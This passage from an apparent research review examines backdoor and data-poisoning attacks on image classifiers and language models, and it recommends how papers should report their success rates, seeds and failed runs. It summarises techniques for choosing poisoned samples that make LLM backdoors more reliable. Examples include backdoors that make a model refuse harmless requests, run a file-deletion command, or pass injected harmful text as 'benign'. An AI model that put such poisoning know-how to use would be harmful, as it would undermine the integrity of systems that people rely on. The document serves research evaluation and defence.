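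In language models, the differences can be larger still. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B with three backdoors. For each one, they changed only which examples they poisoned, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Success rates across the three backdoors ranged from 3% to 80%.

To find strong sets of poisoned examples, the researchers fine-tuned the model on each of 500 random sets and measured the results. They then trained a small language model to predict an attack's strength from the text of its poisoned examples. They used this predictor to score 500,000 new sets, then tested eight of the most promising and two random ones. They added the results to the predictor's training data and repeated the process. The next table shows the outcome after 1,500 fine-tuning runs, with 100 or 200 clean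 examples in each run.

| Backdoor | Poisoned examples | Random sets, average | Best of 1,500 random sets | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 4 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Output a file-deletion command | 5 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 2 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

These gaps are probably close to the largest that the choice of samples can produce. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of examples at which each attack worked at all, and results vary most near that threshold.

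Their refusal backdoor also shows that ranking examples one by one has limits, because an example's usefulness depends on which others are in the set. The four examples that were best individually gave a success rate of 49% together, while a set built by repeatedly adding the example that helped most gave 76%. Four copies of the single best example gave 0%.

Even with well-chosen samples, an attack can fail if the poisoning rate is too low. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports tests of one selection strategy at several poisoning rates. On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time at poisoning rates of 1% and 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, its success rate was zero at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and only about 60% at 10%.

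### What the attacker has to know

To choose the best images to poison, an attacker must be able to read much of the training set and alter any image in it, which rules out attackers who can only add a few images. Selection by clustering requires little more than this access. FUS also requires a surrogate for the victim's training, and an attacker who controls only the data has to guess the victim's settings.

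Xia and colleagues selected images to poison under one training configuration and trained the victim model under others, varying the architecture, optimizer, batch size and learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the selected images still raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 percentage points over randomly chosen ones and reduced the number of poisoned images needed by 14% to 59%.

Li, Sun and colleagues ran a similar test but emphasized how well the selected samples transferred. They selected images with FUS on a VGG16 trained with SGD, then trained three architectures with four optimizer settings each. With the Blend trigger, FUS beat random selection by 8.4 points when the victim's settings matched the attacker's, and by 4.7 to 9.8 points in the other 11 combinations. In all 12, FUS removed 40% to 60% of the failures that random selection left, so most of the advantage survived the mismatch.

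The selected images also outperformed random ones by 5.2 to 8.9 points when the augmentation changed. This range excludes the results for random color changes, which repeat the same numbers for all three architectures and probably contain a copying error. Rerunning the search with the victim's real settings usually found even stronger subsets, so the attacker lost part of the possible gain when the settings didn't match.

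A search with FUS took about two and a half hours on CIFAR-10, and the attacker has to repeat it for each new trigger. The similarity method of Li, Sun and colleagues took 17 seconds once a pre-trained network was available.

The clustering method chooses samples without using the victim's training settings, but its results still depend on them. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 92.6% to 98.3% when the victim used SGD and 86.3% to 91.8% with Adam. SGD also gave higher clean accuracy, so choosing the optimizer for accuracy would have made the attack more successful in this test. Attacks using the selected images succeeded at least 97% of the time on three convolutional networks and about 90% of the time on a small transformer.

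Evidence of transfer is weaker for language models. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models on the sets they had selected on LLaMA-3-8B. The best of ten selected sets beat the best of ten random ones on six of the nine models for two of the three backdoors, and on four for the third. If selection made no difference, the selected sets would still win on at least six of nine models about a quarter of the time.

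### Separating the subset from the training run

To find out how much of the spread in success rates comes from the subset, an experimenter can train on each of several subsets with several seeds. The variance between single runs then has two parts:

total variance = variance between the subsets' true averages + average variance within a subset

The first part comes from the choice of samples and the second from the randomness of training. Suppose, in an invented experiment, that ten subsets are each used for five runs. Runs on the same subset have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the ten subset averages have a standard deviation of 9. Five runs do not average out all the training noise, so the experimenter subtracts what remains:

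9² − 6²/5 = 73.8

The choice of subset therefore contributes a standard deviation of √73.8, or 8.6 points. It accounts for about two-thirds of the variance between single runs (73.8/(73.8 + 36)).

Holding the subset fixed and changing the training seed measures the second part directly. The reverse test, with one training seed and many subsets, is harder to interpret. Replacing a few images changes the gradients, and small differences can grow as training continues. Two runs with the same seed may therefore give very different results even if neither subset is better on average. Using several seeds for every subset solves this problem and could show, for example, whether one unlucky subset caused the three weak Adap-Patch results at 5% poisoning.

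The main results of the image studies do not separate the effect of sample selection from that of training randomness. Wu and colleagues attribute the large fluctuations between repeated attacks to random selection, but repeating an attack usually changes the training randomness too, and their comparison of selection rules does not test that explanation. Yang and colleagues repeated selection and training together, so their standard deviations combine both sources.

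The Imagenette results with BadNets suggest that the choice of poisoned samples can matter a great deal, since random selection had a standard deviation of 14.7 points and no other method exceeded 5.7. On CIFAR-10 with the same trigger, though, random selection had a lower standard deviation than five of the six other methods. Standard deviations from five runs are too imprecise to establish how much the choice matters.

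Muhamed and colleagues come closest to testing both sources. In their main experiments, every training step used the whole dataset, which removes the random order of batches and makes the runs reproducible. Differences between the results therefore come from the poisoned set. They then retrained on the selected sets with ordinary small batches and several seeds. The selected sets still did better on average than those chosen by a rival method, but results varied by seed. The two tests used different training procedures, so their results cannot be combined to calculate how much of the variance came from each source.

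A single reproducible run can be misleading. In one check, the researchers doubled the amount of clean data and kept the selected poisoned sets unchanged. Training on the whole dataset at each step gave a success rate of 0%, but training on the same data in small batches gave up to 71% on individual seeds.

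## What a backdoor paper should report

A backdoor's success rate can change with the victim's training settings, the random seed and the choice of poisoned samples. Readers can see these effects only if authors report enough about their runs. Authors already have some of this information and need only the space to include it. The rest requires extra training runs, which can be expensive.

### What authors report now

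*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 80% came with code. At the AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported the attack success rate, but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At the security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. A low attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy, because a defense can also stop a backdoor by ruining the model.

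The researchers recorded each paper's datasets, attacks, poisoning rates and metrics, among other things. The number of training runs is not on their list, so the survey does not show how many of the 183 papers repeated their experiments.

Abad and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by running each defense ten times against the ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The attack probably worked every time, since Tajalli and colleagues reached 99.8% attack success in a single run with less poisoned data on the same dataset and architecture. If so, most of the variation came from the defenses. Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include repeated runs and report their spread.

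No one seems to have made a similar count for attack papers. The closest is a survey by Lachnit and Karame, who found no public code for 11 of 31 federated backdoor attacks. Other researchers would have to reimplement those 11 attacks before testing a new seed. Among the studies discussed above, the number of runs per configuration ranges from one to 32 (Carlini and Terzis). *Dark Distillation* (2025), which attacks distilled datasets (small synthetic substitutes for large training sets), used ten seeds and reported means and standard deviations.

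*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 papers in the neighboring field of language processing and classified more than half as using random seeds in risky ways. One of these ways is fixing a single seed to make results replicable, as Lachnit and Karame did.

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. Authors must state on it whether they report error bars or something equivalent, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also name the source of variation that the error bars capture and say whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason, such as the amount of computing required.

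A backdoor paper could satisfy these rules without showing what a second training run would give. If an attack succeeds on 90% of 9,000 triggered test images, the authors could report "90% ± 0.3", correctly explain that the error comes from the choice of test images, and answer "yes".

Some items in the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* would help more here: the range of hyperparameters considered, the method used to pick the best ones, and the exact number of training runs.

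### A table of settings and who chose them

A paper should list every training setting in one table, along with who would control it in a real attack and why the authors chose its value. The next table does this for the patch attack by Tajalli and colleagues, the running example in the first section.

| Setting | Value | Who controls it | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate and target class | 5%, first class | Attacker | The authors |
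| Optimizer and weight decay | SGD with momentum 0.9, 0.0005 | Victim | Related work |
| Length and schedule | 200 epochs, learning rate divided by 10 at 100 and 150 | Victim | Related work |
| Batch size | 100 | Victim | Memory limits and exact poisoned counts |
| Augmentation | As in BackdoorBench | Victim | BackdoorBench |
| Starting learning rate | Missing from the appendix | Victim | Unclear |

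The batch size shows why the last two columns are useful. The study used batches of 100 because some of its ten attacks insert poison into each batch during training, and at a rate of 5% each batch then holds exactly five poisoned images. That reason makes sense for an attacker who runs the training, as in WaNet, but a victim who unknowingly trains on patched images would never choose a batch size that way. The choice probably does little harm here, but readers can judge that only because the study gives its reason.

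In federated learning, the table should have separate columns for honest and malicious clients. Lachnit and Karame's table of 15 attacks is a good model. For one of the attacks, they could not find the momentum, weight decay or batch size even in the code. The table should also give the full schedule for each learning rate, because a single number would not show changes such as the drop in the honest clients' learning rate when the attack begins in A3FL.

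Papers on backdoor detectors need such a table too. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that a detector's score also depends on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoored model.

### Clean accuracy next to two other numbers

The clean accuracy of a backdoored network is hard to interpret by itself. Authors should put two other accuracies next to it.

A backdoor paper should first report the accuracy of a network trained on clean data with the same settings. If the backdoored network is much less accurate on clean images, the attack has damaged the model and a user might notice. Tajalli and colleagues include this comparison for every dataset. On CIFAR-100, their WaNet attack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images, but the backdoored network's clean accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 73.3% for the clean network. Someone who received that model from an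 outside trainer and knew what accuracy to expect could well reject it.

A backdoor paper should also report the accuracy of a clean network trained with a standard recipe for the same data, which helps readers spot settings that favor the attacker. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 94%, each figure has a standard error of about 0.24 points from the choice of test images alone, so a difference of half a point between two networks could easily be chance.

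### Success across the settings a victim might use

Authors who claim that an attack works on ordinary victims should vary at least the learning rate, training length, weight decay and augmentation, because clean accuracy alone cannot show how easily a network learns the trigger.

Testing every combination of three values for four settings takes 3⁴ = 81 runs. Changing one setting at a time takes only nine, but it can miss combinations that matter. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ranking of settings suggests that combinations account for much of the variation in resistance.

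As a reasonable compromise, authors could draw 20 random combinations of training settings from ranges that victims plausibly use, train a model on each with a new seed, and plot attack success against clean accuracy. They would then set aside the runs whose accuracy no victim would accept. If the attack succeeds in nearly all the remaining runs, it doesn't depend on one particular combination of settings. If it fails in several, the authors can check whether those runs share something, such as a high learning rate, and repeat them with more seeds to rule out chance.

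Varying the settings also answers an objection to varying only the seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* lists comparing methods this way as another risky practice. In backdoor experiments, even 100 seeds at one learning rate cannot show what would happen at another.

### Success against the amount of poison

Authors should plot the attack success rate against the poisoning rate and give the number of poisoned samples for each point. The plot shows how far the main result is from the poisoning rate at which the attack starts to fail.

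A backdoor paper should report how far its setup is from the threshold where the attack becomes unreliable. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the attack always succeeded with 25 poisoned examples but only about half the time with 19, so a small change could bring the 25-example attack back to the threshold.

Changing the trigger raised the number of examples the attack needed. When the attacker replaced the technical citation with a phrase about an administrator's authorization, 25 examples gave an average success rate of only 79.4% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. A larger model needed fewer examples. Five examples gave a 58% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version but had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Readers could not have predicted either change from the 100% result alone.

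### Every seed's result

With five or ten runs, authors can print every success rate, because summary statistics can hide the failures a reader needs to know about.

In the invented example from the first section, five seeds gave 99, 98, 97, 96 and 60%. Abad and colleagues suggest reporting the standard deviation, the interquartile range or the coefficient of variation. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, here 96% and 98%, so it is only two points and the failed run does not affect it. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 19%. It reflects the failure, but a reader could not tell from it whether one run was bad or all five were scattered.

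Symmetric error bars can also extend past 100%, a problem NeurIPS warns authors about. For example, Corallo and colleagues report a success rate of 0.599 ± 0.489, which has an upper end of 109%. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of seeds in image classification, recommends reporting the minimum and maximum along with the mean and standard deviation. The minimum would reveal the 60% run, but it tends to fall as authors add runs, so they should also report the number of runs.

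That study found that ordinary accuracy stays fairly close to its mean when the seed changes. Attack success rates can instead split into two groups, high where the backdoor worked and low where it failed, which researchers used to stable accuracy may not expect.

### What a few successful runs can prove

Suppose an attack fails completely in a fraction f of training runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − f^n. The second and third columns of the table below use f = 40%. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with n successes in n runs, at 95% confidence.

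| Runs | All succeed | At least one succeeds | Highest failure rate if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% | 63% |
| 5 | 8% | 99% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.99% | 26% |

A single run would make this unreliable attack look successful 60% of the time. Authors who trained with three seeds would see all three runs succeed, and so miss the problem, 22% of the time. If they trained five times and reported only the best result, the attack would look successful 99% of the time.

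The last column comes from solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack succeeds in all five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, because an attack that fails that often would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. To show at the same confidence level that an attack fails less than 10% of the time, authors would need 29 runs without a failure.

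Mixed results from a few runs are also imprecise. WaNet was weak in two of five runs, which by the standard exact calculation is compatible with a true share of weak runs anywhere from 5% to 85%. Five runs were enough to show that WaNet's success varies, but too few to estimate precisely how often it is weak.

Researchers can report the best of several runs without intending to mislead. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* points out that researchers change their methods many times before submitting a paper, and each change, even one with no real effect, also tries out new random choices. Competing teams can do the same collectively without knowing it. If five teams each try a different but equally unreliable attack and only those with good results publish, the published attacks will look better than they are.

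Researchers should settle on a method first, then train it with seeds they didn't use to develop it. If the attacker controls training, a paper can still report the best run, as long as it also gives the number of attempts.

### Separate seeds for the poisoned samples

One seed should control which samples the attacker poisons, and another should control the victim's training. If one seed controls both, as in the LoRA adapter study, readers can't tell whether the spread in results comes from the choice of poisoned samples or from the training.

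Using separate seeds to choose the poisoned subset and to train the model need not require extra runs. Nine runs could consist of three poisoned subsets with three training seeds each, instead of nine seeds that change everything at once. Three subsets are too few to measure the effect of subset choice precisely, but a subset that did badly with all three training seeds would stand out.

Authors should also publish the list of poisoned samples. Tajalli and colleagues stored this list for each run, along with the seed, attack configuration and results, and released the poisoned data for three of their four datasets. Other researchers can therefore retrain on the same poisoned images with new seeds.

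### Failed runs

Leaving out failed runs can change a result more than any training setting. Tajalli and colleagues report all 76 of their main configurations, including 15 with success rates below 60%. Six of those 15 are among the eight Adap-Patch configurations, which cover four datasets and two poisoning rates. The average success rate across all eight is 32%. If the researchers had left out the six weak results, it would have been 79%.

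Authors can reasonably exclude a run if the program crashed or the network never learned its main task, because such a run cannot show whether the backdoor works. They should set the exclusion rule before they see the attack's results, apply it to every attack, and report how many runs they excluded. If the network learned its main task but the backdoor failed, the run belongs in the average.

A backdoor paper should also report what it counts as a successful attack. In the LoRA adapter study, the attacker wants the model to label a harmful text "benign". If the model answers with neither "benign" nor "injection", the evaluation also counts this as a success, because the harmful text was not flagged. That makes sense for a user who relies on the model as a filter, but a broken adapter that produced only nonsense would get a perfect attack success rate. The adapters' high clean accuracy makes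 this unlikely here, but separate counts of "benign" answers and answers with neither label would show whether it happened.

NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the full project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed runs. Readers can then learn whether there were other runs, but not how they turned out.

### The same effort for every attack

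Researchers who propose a new attack usually have to show that it beats older ones, and they know best how to tune their own. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defense or spending the same effort on tuning each one. This advice applies equally to attacks. They used defaults themselves and acknowledge that this probably made several defenses look weaker than they could be.

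Unequal tuning can make one attack look better than another through noise alone. Suppose two attacks each have an average success rate of 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Researchers try 20 variants of their new attack, none of which changes its average success rate, and run the older attack once. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new attack will appear to lead by about nine points. This lead would disappear if the researchers retrained the chosen variant with new seeds.

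When a new attack that only poisons data is compared with an older one, both should get equal tuning of the choices an attacker controls, such as the trigger's strength. The victim's learning rate and training length should be the same for both attacks and should not be chosen to suit either. If researchers adjust the victim's settings until their own attack works and then test the older attack under those settings, the comparison favors their attack even though the settings are identical.

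Compared methods should also get the same number of runs. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which trains networks to recognize other networks that contain backdoors, averages most results over three seeds but runs one rival method only once. For the patch attack, the standard deviations of the repeated methods ranged from 0.000 to 0.122 on a score where 1 is perfect, which is too wide a range to estimate how much the single-run result might have varied. The paper discloses the difference in runs, so readers can at least discount that comparison.

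### Shared trials

The 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues is a good model for comparing attacks. They used a seed to choose the target images and the images to be poisoned at random, and gave every attack the same selections so that none could win by getting easier images. With the benchmark's 100 pass-or-fail trials, the standard error of a success rate is at most 5 percentage points. With the ten trials in one of the original papers, it can be as high as 16.

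Shared draws can also save runs. If two attacks have standard deviations s_A and s_B, and their results on the same draw have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ · s_A · s_B

If two results each have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of 14.1 points. With a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 6.3 points, and matching this precision with uncorrelated results would take five times as many runs. The real correlation may be much lower, and authors can estimate it from their own results.

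A benchmark for ordinary backdoors could publish ten lists of images to poison and require each attack to use all ten. Clean-label attacks would need separate lists because they poison only images from the target class. Papers should also report each run's success rate over many triggered images, not just one as in the 2021 benchmark.

### When repeated training costs too much

The usual objection to these recommendations is that they require too much computing. Schwarzschild and colleagues cut their trials from 100 to 25 for the test that trained networks from scratch on a larger dataset, so that researchers with modest resources could use it. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 runs, or about an hour and a half per run. Repeating everything five times would have taken more than two years. For a large language model, even a second run may be impractical.

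But authors don't have to repeat every experiment. At the average time per run, ten trials of one configuration for each of 15 defenses would take about nine days. Tajalli and colleagues used 16 extra runs, about a fifth as many as in their main comparison, to discover that WaNet's success was unstable. An author with a fixed budget could drop one of four datasets and use the time for more seeds, so that readers would know which results to trust.

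The LoRA adapter study concentrated its repeats near the threshold. Its two sweeps took 36 runs in total, while training three adapters at every number of poisoned examples from 0 to 50 would have taken 153.

Repeating runs only near the threshold can miss unreliable configurations, because the first sweep has one run per point and a lucky run can make a configuration look safe. WaNet's main run reached 98.5%, so an author who repeated only borderline results would not have repeated it. Authors should therefore always repeat the configuration behind the paper's main claim a few times.

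Authors can also choose the number of runs in stages, for example by starting with three seeds and going on to ten if the results disagree. This saves computing time when an attack almost always works or almost always fails. But if an attack fails 40% of the time, three runs will disagree only 72% of the time. In the other 28%, the authors would stop too early, usually after three successes. The paper therefore has to state the stopping rule.

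For large language models, authors can repeat the experiment on smaller ones and train the large model once. The small models show how much results vary and roughly where the threshold lies, but they are an imperfect guide because the threshold can move with model size, as it did for the adapters. Repeating the experiment at two or three sizes helps authors check whether the spread changes too. If the poison enters during fine-tuning, authors can also pretrain once and repeat only the fine-tuning. This leaves out any variation from pretraining, so authors should state which stage their error bars cover.

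If only one run is feasible, authors can still limit their claim to what one run can show. One success shows that a model of that size can acquire the backdoor under those settings, which may be enough for a security warning. It does not show that the attack is reliable or that it beats another attack by five points. A single failure shows even less, because an attack that works in 60% of runs will fail on the first try 40% of the time, and a reader could wrongly conclude that large models resist it.
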